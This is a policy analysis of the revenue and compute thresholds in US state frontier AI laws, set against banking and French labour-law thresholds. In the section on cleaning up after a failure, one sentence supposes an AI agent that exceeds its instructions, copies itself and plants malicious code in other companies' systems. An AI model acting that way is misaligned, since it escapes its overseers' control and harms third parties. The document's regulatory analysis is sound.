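| Anthropic, early 2025 | About $11 billion committed by Amazon and Google | Perhaps $390 million to $550 million in 2024 | Unknown |
| DeepSeek, early 2025 | Paid for by its founder's hedge fund | Below about $205 million a year | About 3 × 10^24 for V3 |
| Moonshot AI, mid-2025 | More than $1 billion raised | Unknown | About 3 × 10^24 for Kimi K2 |

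### Large models with little revenue

Safe Superintelligence is the clearest candidate for a developer with plenty of compute and no revenue. Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist of OpenAI, co-founded the company in 2024 with a plan to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. At the computing prices assumed earlier, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $139 million, so $3 billion would pay for about 21 of them. Outsiders don't know whether the company has done any runs of this size.

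If it has, it is a frontier developer but not a large one, and it would have few duties under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). The law requires a developer to publish basic facts about a model only when it makes the model available to others, so a laboratory that keeps its models to itself would not have to do so. Only large developers must send the state summaries of internal risks. The laboratory's main remaining duty would be to report serious incidents.

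The rule on affiliates closes part of this gap. In early 2025 xAI's own sales were modest, but Elon Musk also controlled the social network X, which earned billions of dollars a year. The two companies' combined revenue would have made xAI a large developer. The exemption therefore helps mainly independent laboratories, including those in which a much richer company holds a minority stake.

### A back-test on Anthropic

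Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. By that measure, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was the leading model when it came out in March 2024. Anthropic would not have qualified as large under today's $500 million revenue threshold. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that annualised revenue (monthly revenue multiplied by twelve) grew from zero to about $100 million during 2023, so revenue for the whole year must have been lower. Amazon and Google had agreed to invest up to $6 billion in Anthropic, but their revenue would not have counted towards the threshold because they held minority stakes.

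The model would also have fallen below the compute threshold. Anthropic has not published the model's training compute, but outside estimates are only a little above 10^25 operations. Anthropic would therefore not have counted as a frontier developer and would have had no duties under the law, even though its model was the highest-scoring in the world.

Anthropic's example shows that a small company can lead the field, but it doesn't show that the law would have missed a catastrophe. Anthropic tested Claude 3 Opus for dangerous capabilities and judged that the model did not need stronger safeguards, so a threshold that exempted the company may have been appropriate to the danger.

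It is harder to tell whether Anthropic crossed the threshold the following year. Its annualised revenue grew from about $100 million to about $1 billion during 2024. Revenue for the calendar year was about $390 million if it grew by a constant percentage each month, or about $550 million if it grew by a constant dollar amount. Fast-growing companies usually grow by something closer to a constant percentage, so Anthropic's 2024 revenue was probably a little below the threshold. Had California's law been in force in 2025, Anthropic might have spent that whole year in the lighter tier.

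In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. By August the company's annualised revenue was above $5 billion. A developer can therefore reach ten times the revenue threshold, and release a model that its own staff worry about, before the state classifies it as large.

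### Strong models from less compute

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model uses about 37 billion parameters to process each token, a small fraction of its total. The standard approximation of training compute (six times active parameters times tokens) gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or a thirtieth of the threshold in the state laws. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, another Chinese model, comes to about 3 × 10^24 by the same method. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 with further training in step-by-step reasoning, which came close to OpenAI's best public model on several tests of mathematics and programming.

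Such figures can leave out much of the work behind a model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) uses DeepSeek's V3 as its main example. DeepSeek reported a direct cost of less than $6 million, but that total excluded training an R1 model whose output DeepSeek used to improve V3. The paper proposes counting everything a developer spends on a project, including synthetic data, teacher models and discarded versions.

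The teacher model, R1, is probably not the largest omission from V3's published compute total. DeepSeek built R1 on V3's own base model and later put the cost of the additional training at about $294,000. The V3 report also excluded earlier research and experiments, which may have cost far more. Even so, the full total would have to be thirty times the published one to reach 10^26 operations.

Distillation creates a larger gap when a developer distils someone else's model. California counts the compute a developer uses to train and modify its own model, but not the compute used to train a model it learns from. A startup could train on the answers of a competitor's model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, use 2 × 10^25 operations itself and not be covered by the law. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. A developer that distils its own large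 model remains a frontier developer because it trained the large model, but it doesn't have to publish a report on the smaller one.

Reinforcement learning is less of a loophole, because California includes the compute used for it in the total. But no rule counts the compute a model uses to answer questions, which can improve results a great deal. If a model has a 20% chance of breaking into a certain computer system on each attempt, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 89%. An attacker can easily tell when an attempt has worked, so the extra attempts are as useful as a much better model, with no increase in training compute.

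In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argues that this shift could undermine laws built on training compute. Regulators can watch the few companies that can afford enormous training runs while progress depends on those runs, but if it comes from reasoning and better data, more companies can compete and regulators may not know whom to watch. Caputo wrote in early 2025, when several companies' largest runs had reportedly disappointed them. Training runs have kept growing since then, as Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 shows, so compute still identifies most of the leaders, though it is less reliable for finding the companies just behind them.

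### How fast a compute threshold erodes

Better methods reduce the compute that a given capability requires. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, the number of years before a capability that took 10^26 operations takes only 10^25 is:

ln(10) / ln(g)

This is about 2.1 years if the fall is threefold each year, and about 1.3 years if it is sixfold. Published estimates vary a good deal.

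| Estimate | Fall in compute per year | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI in 2020, for image recognition | 1.7-fold | 4.4 years |
| Epoch AI in 2024, for language models: slow end | 1.8-fold | 3.9 years |
| Epoch AI in 2024: central estimate | 2.8-fold | 2.2 years |
| Amodei's guess in 2025 | 4-fold | 1.7 years |
| Epoch AI in 2024: fast end | 5.3-fold | 1.4 years |

Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that a fixed threshold will miss efficient new models while still covering older, inefficient ones. It assumes that efficiency doubles every 16 months. That rate matches OpenAI's figure for image recognition but is probably too slow for today's language models.

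Governor Newsom signed California's law in September 2025. If the computation needed to match a given model falls by a factor of three each year, a developer could match a model trained that month on 10^26 operations with 10^25 operations by late 2027. If it falls by a factor of six each year, the developer could do so by early 2027. In either case, the computing cost would fall from about $139 million to about $14 million even if chips became no cheaper.

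These calculations assume that every developer can use the best methods. Companies keep some methods secret, and a technique that saves compute in a very large run may save less in a small one. A small developer may therefore need more than two years, unless it can distil the leader's model or hire the leader's staff.

### Foreign developers and open weights

The state laws apply to developers anywhere if people in the state can use their models, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. But to enforce its law, California would have to sue for a penalty of at most $1 million per violation. A company with no offices or customers in the United States could ignore the judgment, and people could still download its model from servers abroad.

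V3 falls below the compute threshold, so the California law doesn't cover it. If DeepSeek trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, its status would depend on revenue that outsiders can't check. The company said in 2025 that its services would earn about $562,000 a day, or $205 million a year, if every user paid full price, and that its real income was much lower. But its founder also controls a hedge fund, High-Flyer, whose revenue would count as well. The California Legislature wanted definitions that outsiders could verify, which is hardest for a private company abroad.

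DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their models' weights, the parameters that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can then run the model and train away its refusals. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were, on average, about three months behind the best models overall. A year earlier, using different measures, it had estimated a gap of about a year. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put the gap at four to eight months in December 2025.

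A single figure for the gap hides differences between fields. The institute's hacking tests, for example, measure only cyber skills, so a short lag there would not mean that open models were equally close in biology. Developers may train their models to do well on popular benchmarks, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. Leading companies also use some models internally before releasing them, so the true frontier may be further ahead than public comparisons suggest.

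Even a short lag can take a developer below the threshold. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, a developer that matches a 10^26-operation model eight months later needs only about 4.8 × 10^25 operations. It has no duties under the state laws, although its model is as capable as one the laws cover.

### The case against the exemption

California's law addresses catastrophic risk from a model's capabilities, which do not depend on its developer's sales. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post written before the bill passed, objects that a model trained with 10^26 operations is no safer because a lean startup trained it. The post also argues that large companies could avoid the rules by buying from exempt developers. But it considers the law's costs greater than its benefits for companies of every size, so the inconsistency of exempting startups could be a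 reason to exempt everyone as easily as a reason to cover startups.

The state's own advisers had already warned against this type of threshold in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which calls generic thresholds based on the developer "generally undesirable". The advisers cite DeepSeek as a small company with an influential model, and note that even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI are small by some conventional measures, such as staff numbers. They also worry that a threshold could catch a huge retailer that is only experimenting with AI.

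The law's combination of tests resolves half of the objection. A retailer is exempt unless it trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, but low revenue alone can still keep a company out of the strictest tier.

The legislature's findings contain the same tension. In one, the legislature gives its aim as "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". That would justify sparing small companies with ordinary models, which the compute threshold already does. The revenue threshold also spares small companies at the frontier, but the finding doesn't mention them. In another finding, the legislature accepts that models from smaller companies, or less advanced models, could one day pose a serious risk of catastrophe, and that the state might then need further laws.

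Supporters of the exemption can reply that almost no such companies exist. Only a handful of companies train models above 10^26 operations, and nearly all of them have large revenues. A framework for catastrophic risk costs money, and requiring one from every newcomer could protect incumbents from competition. It may be reasonable to wait until more such companies exist, as the legislature proposed.

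This reply is strongest now and will weaken over the next few years if more developers pass 10^26, as forecasts suggest. The exemption also saves the least money in the cases where it does the most harm. A laboratory that can spend $139 million on one training run can afford a few specialists to write a risk plan. If the plan cost $5 million, it would add less than 4% to the cost of that run. Revenue is a poor measure of ability to pay in an industry where investors cover most of the costs.

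Shadid (2025) fears in *Will California's New AI Law Lead to National Standards — or Chaos?* that exempt startups will take more risks, but he gives no example of one that has. These startups may still be careful for other reasons, such as the demands of customers or investors.

A second reply is that a model behind the frontier adds little new danger, since criminals could already use a stronger one. Toner and Fist, summarising a series of workshops on AI regulation, distinguish two meanings of "frontier". It can mean the models at the cutting edge, where nobody knows what to expect, or any model above a certain level of danger. A law about the cutting edge can stop covering older capabilities because people have had time to study them, but a law about danger must keep covering the dangerous ones, because a model that can help to make a virus can still do so after better models appear.

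The second reply also assumes that people can use both models in the same way. The developer of a closed model can block suspicious users, improve its safeguards or withdraw the model. If a small developer then publishes an equally capable model with open weights, people can get the same capability without any of those controls, so the second model may add most of the risk. The argument for exempting the second model is stronger if its developer also keeps it closed, or if an equally capable open model is already available.

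### Four possible remedies

The table compares four changes to the state laws, assuming that the lab in the middle column has no revenue and that each change leaves the rest of the law as it is.

| Remedy | Lab with a model above 10^26 | Equally capable model below 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Count research spending as an alternative to revenue | Full duties if it spends enough | No duties |
| Use capability tests as a trigger | Full duties after a positive test | Full duties after a positive test |
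| Strengthen the light duties | Light duties with penalties | No duties |
| Let officials designate developers | Full duties if officials act | Full duties if officials act |

A trigger based on research spending would cover laboratories that have investors but no customers. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan have proposed one, and Anthropic's framework includes one set at $1 billion a year. The spending trigger has to be an alternative to a revenue trigger, which it is not in the FRONTIER Act. Otherwise, laboratories with no sales would still be exempt.

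A spending threshold can also replace the compute threshold. Reason Foundation describes a Michigan bill that would cover any company that had spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. DeepSeek put the cost of V3 at about $5.6 million, which would just meet the second test. Anthropic probably met both in early 2024. But the bill would cover many models with no dangerous abilities, and the $5 million test would become easier to avoid as training got cheaper.

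Casper and colleagues recommend separate triggers for cost and compute, so that the rules apply to a developer that passes either one. Paying people to write training data reduces compute but raises costs, while having a model generate the data does the reverse. Using both triggers therefore makes it harder for a developer to avoid the rules by substituting one for the other. Casper and colleagues would also exempt work that only reduces risk, so that a developer isn't penalised for testing its model more thoroughly.

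Capability tests are the only trigger that measures the danger itself. Bommasani and colleagues find them promising but doubt that any set of tests is yet trustworthy enough. A developer cannot know its results before training, so duties meant to apply during training would start too late. It also has a reason not to look hard for dangerous abilities if finding them brings new duties. The report cites an earlier New York AI law that let companies decide for themselves whether it applied to them, and hardly any complied.

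Open-weight models are easier to test because a government laboratory can download one and test it without the developer's help, even if the developer is in China. The result might come too late to stop people from copying the model, but the laboratory could still warn hospitals or power companies what to expect. Regulators could also use training compute as an easy first filter and test only the models above a low threshold, such as 10^25 floating-point operations.

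California could strengthen the light duties it already places on every frontier developer. Its civil penalties apply only to large developers, so a small one that hid a serious incident would break the law without risking the $1 million fine. Extending the penalty to every frontier developer would cost honest companies nothing. The state could also require a short risk summary for models in internal use, which would cover developers that never release a model.

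Governor Newsom proposed going further in November 2026. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports recommendations for baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow", with independent testing during training, development and release. The proposals would also let the state order the shutdown of a dangerous model. If "all" includes developers below the revenue threshold, this would end most of the exemption. But it would make little sense to require the same tests of OpenAI and a company that makes a simple customer-service chatbot, so the state would still have to set a minimum threshold based on something other than revenue.

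The EU can already designate a model below its compute threshold. California could give a state agency a similar power over developers, using evidence such as test results, the number of users and whether the weights are public. Designation is the most flexible remedy, and it would avoid the problem at West, where a dangerous chemical was on neither federal list. But it works only if officials are willing to act, and American financial regulators have designated no company since 2014.

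An agency would also need to find out about the model. In California, the law's whistleblower protections cover only certain staff at frontier developers, so an engineer at a company whose models are all below 10^26 operations has to rely on the state's general employment law. Developers also don't have to report incidents involving smaller models. Extending both rules to models above 10^25 operations would give the agency more warning and require little paperwork from a company where nothing had gone wrong.

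Toner and Fist describe an alternative that depends less on officials, in which the rules cover a broad group of developers and each one can show that it should be exempt. A state could presume that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP needs a risk plan, whatever its developer earns, and exempt developers whose models do poorly on independent tests. The EU uses much the same method. A startup with a weak model would have to pay for the tests, but the developer of an efficient and dangerous model could no longer avoid the rules just by having few customers.

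## How firms respond to thresholds and how thresholds age

A young company with few customers may fall below a revenue threshold without trying. Other firms stay below it on purpose, and some cross it by a wide margin when they buy a competitor. A threshold can also go out of date, because prices rise and technology improves while the number in the law stays the same.

### The main thresholds compared

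The last column names the best-known firm, site or service that fell outside duties that officials or critics thought it should have had.

| Rule | Indicator | What it stands for | Who applies it | How it changes | Best-known miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank categories | Total assets and four other amounts | Damage from a failure | Federal Reserve | New rules, within limits set by Congress | Silicon Valley Bank |
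| EU small-bank rules | Assets up to €5 billion, plus eight conditions | Simplicity and low impact | National supervisors and the ECB | New EU legislation | None well known |
| Global bank score | Share of large banks' activity worldwide | Damage from a failure | Basel Committee and national regulators | Yearly recalculation | Silicon Valley Bank |
| US nonbank designation | Ten factors, no fixed number | Threat to financial stability | Financial Stability Oversight Council | New guidance | MetLife, if the council was right about it |
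| EU Digital Markets Act | Turnover or market value, and users | Power over access to customers | European Commission | Investigations can add services below the thresholds | Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services |
| US chemical lists | Weight of a listed substance | Size of a possible accident | OSHA and EPA | New agency rules | West Fertilizer Company |
| UK senior managers regime | Mainly assets managed or revenue | Complexity of management | Financial Conduct Authority | Consumer prices, every five years | None well known |
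| US state AI laws | Training compute and revenue | Capability and ability to pay | State agencies | New state legislation | DeepSeek |
| EU AI Act | Training compute | Advanced capabilities | European Commission | Commission decision, subject to veto | DeepSeek |

The indicators left out Silicon Valley Bank's uninsured deposits, the unlisted chemical in the West warehouse and DeepSeek's efficient training. Nothing suggests that any of the three firms kept its numbers down to escape a rule. Economists have a method for finding firms that do.

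### How economists detect avoidance

Researchers compare the number of firms just below a threshold with the number they would expect without it. Small firms far outnumber large ones, and the count usually falls with size in a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales. This pattern is called a power law, as the Banque de France explains.

Suppose the number of firms with n employees is proportional to 1/n², and 1,000 firms have 40 employees. About 666 firms should then have 49 employees, and 640 should have 50. If the real counts are 900 and 350, some firms that would otherwise have 50 or more employees are probably stopping at 49.

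Firms might also cluster near a round number for reasons unrelated to the rule. Researchers can check this by looking for clustering at the same size before the rule existed, and at other round numbers where no duties begin.

### France's 50-employee threshold

The best-known example is in France, where firms that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council (an elected body that represents staff), form a health and safety committee and share profits with employees, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found far more with 49 employees than with 50. It also found fewer firms of each size above the threshold than there would have been without the rules, and estimated from this shortfall that the duties cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour.

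They put the total cost to France at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. More than half of the larger figure therefore comes from unemployment caused by rigid wages. Small firms gain in this model because they pay lower wages without the extra duties.

Other economists have also studied the spike at 49 employees. In *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, Gourio and Roys (2012) model the duties as a one-off cost when a firm first reaches 50 employees, followed by a payroll tax. ITIF (2021), a US think tank, summarises research on more than 150,000 French firms, which found that firms just below the threshold innovated less, as measured by patent applications.

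But many of the firms that reported 49 employees had more. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) compares two official sources. Employers state their total workforce on tax returns, where a wrong figure carries no tax penalty. They also file payroll records for every employee, with heavy fines for errors. The 2006 tax returns show a large spike in the number of firms at 49 employees. When the researchers recalculated each firm's workforce from payroll records, using the same definition, the spike disappeared.

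The share of firms that report too few employees rises from about 50% to about 70% around the 50-employee threshold, where firms begin to benefit from under-reporting. Firms with 50 employees become more likely to leave out one, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on, which brings the reported number down to 49. The false figures seem to help firms avoid works councils, because unions and staff usually have no other public source. The share of firms with a works council jumps from about 25% to 60% when the reported workforce passes 49, but hardly changes when the actual workforce reaches 50.

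This evidence weakens the cost estimates, which assume that firms above the threshold comply and that firms reporting a size below it do so truthfully. Garicano and colleagues say their results hold up when they consider evasion. But Askenazy and colleagues find that under-reporting firms later grow about as fast as similar firms that report honestly, so the threshold doesn't seem to keep them small. It still changes behaviour, since these firms under-report to avoid the duties, and their staff go without a works council.

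### US banks near $10 billion and $50 billion

Total assets are harder to misstate because auditors and examiners check a bank's accounts. *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2022) studies US banks with more than $1 billion in assets from 2001 to 2019. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 originally imposed stress tests, a cap on debit card fees and a board risk committee at $10 billion, and stricter capital and liquidity rules at $50 billion.

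For every 100 banks with $9 billion to $10 billion in assets, there were 109 with $10 billion to $11 billion before the Act and 42 after it. The economists found no similar bunching at $20 billion or $40 billion, where no new duties began.

They infer the cost of the duties from how far banks are willing to shrink. Let R be the size that the largest bank to shrink would otherwise have had, divided by the threshold. In their model, the duties cost this share of a bank's profits:

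1 − (1 + ln R) / R

At the lower threshold, the largest bank to shrink would otherwise have had about $11 billion. R is then 1.1, which gives a cost of about 0.4% of profits. The cost is this low because a bank pays more for funds as it grows, so the last $1 billion adds little to profits.

The estimated cost is 0.41% of annual profits at the $10 billion threshold and another 0.11% at $50 billion. A bank with $50 billion in assets would pay about $4.16 million a year, enough to hire 52 compliance officers. Two industry surveys had put the cost of the Act at 1.8% and 9.9% of profits, so bankers' own estimates seem too high. After Congress relaxed the rules in 2018, the estimated cost fell by about half at $10 billion and almost disappeared at $50 billion. One would expect this if the method measures the cost of regulation, although the economists had only about a year of data after the change.

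Their model also suggests that the Act slightly increased the market share of banks above $50 billion, even though those banks had the most duties. Medium-sized banks held back their growth, and fewer small banks entered the market. Output at firms that depend on bank loans fell by only 0.02%.

### Crossing by merger

A growing bank cannot stay below the $10 billion asset threshold without turning away business. Once it has to cross, it can buy another bank and spread the fixed cost of the new duties over more assets. Banking Exchange's *Banks' $10 billion question* gives the example of MB Financial, which had $9.26 billion in assets when it was buying Taylor Capital, which had $6.01 billion. Together they would have about $15.3 billion. Liberty Street Economics' *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016) noted that there were many such anecdotes but that nobody seemed to have tested them systematically.

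In *What Explains Bank Asset Growth Since the Global Financial Crisis*, Marsh and Jacobs have since followed banks that had less than $10 billion in assets in mid-2010 and still existed at the end of 2024. Sixty-one had crossed the threshold, including four that had passed $50 billion. The table shows median yearly growth.

| Size at the end of 2024 | Growth in assets | Growth without mergers |
|---|---|---|
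| Below $10 billion | 4.9% | 4.3% |
| $10 billion to $50 billion | 9.9% | 4.6% |
| Above $50 billion | 17% | 7% |

Without mergers, the 57 banks in the middle row would have grown only slightly faster than those that stayed small. But banks that buy other banks end up larger whether or not a threshold exists. A better test would be to check whether mergers are unusually common just below $10 billion, compared with $5 billion or $20 billion.

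Alvero and colleagues estimate that the duties would cost a bank with $10 billion in assets about $660,000 a year, which is very little compared with the price of buying a bank with $6 billion in assets. Either most of these mergers had other causes or the estimate is too low.

Mergers can add risk too. Marsh and Jacobs cite research that found some banks near the threshold looked for riskier banks to buy in order to raise their profits. But the pressure to make a large deal may have eased. According to American Banker, regulators start asking about a bank's plans when it reaches $8 billion, and banks build the new systems well before they cross, which spreads the cost of compliance over several years.

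### Whether AI developers could be studied the same way

*More on SB 53* uses the French threshold to argue that California's $500 million revenue threshold could distort how AI companies grow. The payroll evidence makes France a weaker precedent than it appears. No comparable evidence exists for AI companies, and it would be difficult to collect.

Alvero and colleagues had about 40,000 quarterly observations of banks, but only a handful of companies have trained models with more than 10^26 operations. A fast-growing developer also spends little time near a revenue threshold. If its revenue grows tenfold in a year, it goes from $400 million to $600 million in about two months. Holding back sales to stay under the threshold would probably cost it far more than writing a risk framework.

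Bunching by compute is more plausible, because a developer chooses the size of a training run in advance. If there are more than 200 models above 10^26 by 2030, as Epoch AI has forecast, researchers could compare the number of models just above that level with the number just below. But they would need accurate figures, because an outside estimate that could be wrong by a factor of two cannot distinguish a run of 9 × 10^25 from one of 1.1 × 10^26. The notifications required by the EU AI Act won't fill this gap, because they cover models above its threshold of 10^25 but not those just below.

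Even if every developer published its own figure, a spike just below the threshold could mean that developers were running smaller training runs or that they were filing false reports. To tell which, researchers would need a second source, such as bills from cloud providers, just as they needed payroll records in France. Askenazy and colleagues recommend that French authorities use payroll data to enforce the law, and an AI regulator could use computing bills to do the same.

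Some avoidance would not show up in size data. *More on SB 53* cites a count of about 9,100 US companies with more than $500 million in sales. Any of them would have the full duties if it trained its own frontier model, but could avoid those duties by adapting another developer's model. Adapting a model is also much cheaper, so a count of companies that license models would not show how many wanted to avoid the law. Internal documents about why a company chose to train or adapt a model would be better evidence.

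### How thresholds age

A fixed dollar threshold becomes stricter as the economy grows. US prices and real output each rose by about 40% between 2010 and 2024, on Marsh and Jacobs' figures, so the economy roughly doubled in dollar terms. A bank with $10 billion in assets is now about half as large relative to the economy as a bank that size was when Congress set the threshold. A bank that had $5 billion in 2010 and grew at the typical rate for small banks would have reached $10 billion by the end of 2024. But most banks are still far below the threshold, since 95% have $6 billion or less.

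Inflation doesn't affect a threshold based on the number of employees, but better equipment lets firms below it produce more with the same staff. Compute thresholds age in a similar way, but much faster. More models pass 10^26 operations as training runs grow, while better methods let developers build more capable models below that level.

Lawmakers can correct a dollar threshold by raising it in line with the economy. A compute threshold has to rise if the law is meant to cover the most advanced models, and fall if it is meant to cover dangerous ones. California's law addresses catastrophic risk, which suggests lowering the threshold, but its yearly review is also meant to keep the definitions at the frontier, which suggests raising it.

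### Keeping thresholds up to date

Indexing works best when one published number tracks the change. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority uses consumer prices, and Bowman has suggested nominal GDP for the Federal Reserve's bank categories. If Congress had indexed the $10 billion threshold to consumer prices in 2010, it would have reached about $14 billion by 2024, but indexing to nominal GDP would have raised it to about $20 billion.

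There is no agreed index for adjusting compute thresholds over time. If a threshold of 10^26 operations were adjusted for efficiency gains, after three years it would fall to about 1.7 × 10^25 using Epoch AI's slow estimate of those gains, but to about 7 × 10^23 using its fast one.

Averaging a firm's size over time reduces window dressing and keeps firms from moving in and out of a tier. The method of measurement can determine which rules apply. Under the original Dodd-Frank rules, a bank with $10.2 billion in assets for three quarters and $9.9 billion at year-end would have come under the stress-test rule, which used a four-quarter average. It would have escaped the cap on debit card fees, which used year-end assets, and supervision by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which generally began after four consecutive quarters above $10 billion. Averaging also delays duties for fast-growing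 firms, as it did for Silicon Valley Bank. It has no obvious use for training compute, which is a fixed total for each training run.

Phase-in periods give firms time to prepare and can make avoidance less attractive. France's 2019 PACTE law made some duties, including profit-sharing, apply only after a firm has exceeded the threshold for five consecutive years. Askenazy and colleagues expect this to reduce under-reporting by firms that grow only temporarily. But a firm that reports 49 employees in the fifth year could presumably restart the count. Five years is also far too long for AI. Anthropic went from almost no revenue to an annualised $5 billion in less than three years.

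Periodic review can account for changes that no index captures, but it doesn't guarantee action. In 2019 the Federal Reserve promised to review its thresholds instead of indexing them, and seven years later it was still developing a proposal to update them. California's department can only recommend that the legislature make changes.

Delegated power is quicker, because an official can change the number without a new law. The European Commission can raise or lower its compute threshold, so it can respond both to larger training runs and to better methods. The main risk is that officials never use the power, as US officials have not used theirs to designate nonbanks since 2014. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by requiring officials, by a set date each year, to change the threshold or publish their reasons for keeping it.

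## Whether the banking reasons for proportionality apply to frontier AI

Even a threshold that is up to date and hard to avoid will spare the wrong firms if the reasons for sparing them are mistaken. Lawmakers ask less of small banks partly because their failures do less damage and regulators can usually clean up afterward. Lawmakers also want to limit fixed costs, protect competition and save examiners' time. These last three reasons apply fairly well to AI developers, but the reasons about damage mostly do not.

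### Damage and size

A bank's balance sheet limits the direct damage it can do. If a bank owes $200 million, its creditors can't lose more than that, though a panic may spread to other banks. An AI developer's balance sheet doesn't limit the harm its model can do, which depends on what the model is capable of, who can use it and how far copies spread. A company with twenty employees can publish a model that millions of people download. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that people can copy software without limit, so they can expand a harmful activity fast enough to overwhelm society's defences.

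Training compute is more closely related to risk than revenue is, but the link is still loose. Heim and Koessler describe a chain of correlations in which models trained with more compute tend to make fewer errors in training, models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose more risk. Suppose each of these correlations were 0.8 and each link depended only on the one before it. In a simple linear model, the correlation between compute and risk would be about 0.51, and compute would explain only about a quarter of the variation in risk. The rest would depend on factors such as how many people want to misuse AI and how well hospitals or power companies can cope with an attack.

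### The cost-benefit test for a small developer

In the earlier hypothetical two-bank example, a $5 million governance programme wasted money at the small bank because the bank's failure would cost only $100 million. The same programme can be worthwhile at a small AI developer. If a hypothetical developer's model could contribute to a $20 billion disaster, and the programme cuts the yearly chance of that disaster by 0.1 percentage points, the programme saves an expected $20 million a year, four times its cost.

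The answer reverses if the reduction is below 0.025 percentage points, or one in 4,000, because $5 million divided by $20 billion is 0.00025. The break-even point depends on the size of the harm:

| Cost of the harm | Reduction in yearly probability that justifies $5 million |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 5 percentage points |
| $1 billion, the property damage in California's definition of catastrophic risk | 0.5 percentage points |
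| $20 billion | 0.025 percentage points |
| $100 billion | 0.005 percentage points |

Nobody can measure a change of one in 4,000 in the chance of a disaster that has never happened. But the calculation shows what someone who wants to exempt this developer has to believe. They might believe that the chance of disaster is already below one in 4,000, so even a perfect programme would cost more than it saved. This is probably true of most small developers, whose models can't do anything very dangerous. Or they might believe that the programme would hardly change the outcome, perhaps because criminals could use an equally capable model from someone else.

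A regulator usually can't tell in advance which small developers have a dangerous model. If the programme costs $5 million per developer, and saves $20 million at those with a dangerous model and nothing at the rest, requiring it of everyone is worthwhile only if more than one developer in four has a dangerous model. If a reliable test cost $200,000, the regulator could screen a hundred developers for $20 million and require the programme only where it found a dangerous model. Each one found would save $15 million after the cost of the programme, so the screening would be worthwhile if it found at least two.

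### Cleaning up after a failure

When an insured American bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation usually pays insured depositors within days or moves their accounts to another bank, and the failed bank stops making losses. The system handles most small failures without emergency measures, but Silicon Valley Bank needed them because most of its deposits were uninsured.

A similar process could work for an AI developer that goes bankrupt. Its customers could move to a competitor, though they might have to adapt their software, and an administrator could keep the model's weights secure until a suitable buyer took them over. Harm to people from a model is harder to remedy, and it can happen while the developer is financially healthy.

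If a model runs only on the developer's own servers, the developer can block a user or switch the model off, which stops further misuse but does not undo past attacks. Once a developer has published the weights, nobody can recall every copy or keep the safeguards in place. An AI agent that exceeds its instructions is easy to stop if it runs on machines the developer controls. But if it has copied itself or planted malicious code in other companies' systems, each of those companies has to find and remove the copies or code.

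Insurance could compensate some victims of an AI disaster. Deposit insurance works well partly because the loss is a known sum of money and the insurer covers it only up to a fixed limit. An AI disaster could kill people, which no payment can reverse, and one that caused $20 billion in damage would probably bankrupt a small developer and leave the public to pay.

Incident reporting would help other developers and possible victims respond sooner. Bommasani and colleagues recommend requiring developers to report incidents and letting users report them voluntarily, with a narrow list of reportable harms at first. Most of the cost arises only when something goes wrong, so even a very small developer could afford it. But a developer can't retrieve published weights by reporting an incident. Cleaning up after a failure works less well for AI than for banks, so prevention matters more, especially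 before a small developer takes a step it can't reverse.

### Fixed costs, competition and scarce attention

Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, argue that compliance would divert startups' money and staff from their products and leave fewer competitors. They work for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI startups and so benefits from exemptions. They prefer revenue thresholds because a small team may raise a large sum to train a competitive model, and a threshold based on training cost would treat that team like an established technology company.

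However, their own cost estimate weakens this argument for the most advanced models. They think up to 90% of a model's development cost comes before the final training run. If so, a developer whose final run costs $139 million, the earlier estimate for 10^26 operations, could have spent about $1.4 billion in total, and a $5 million programme would add less than 0.4%. By comparison, the smallest banks in the St. Louis Fed's study spent 8.7% of their running costs on compliance.

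The fixed-cost argument is much stronger for a startup with a total budget of $20 million, because the same programme would take a quarter of that budget. The argument will also get stronger for models at today's compute threshold as computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, which would cut the cost of the $139 million run to about $35 million in just over four years.

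A revenue threshold can also be so high that it exempts large firms as well as small ones. Appenzeller and Perault mention a Texas proposal for a $100 billion threshold, which they think would probably still separate startups from large companies. It would have exempted Anthropic, which had annualised revenue of about $5 billion a few months after they wrote. A threshold that high exempts all but the largest technology companies, regardless of how capable a developer's models are.

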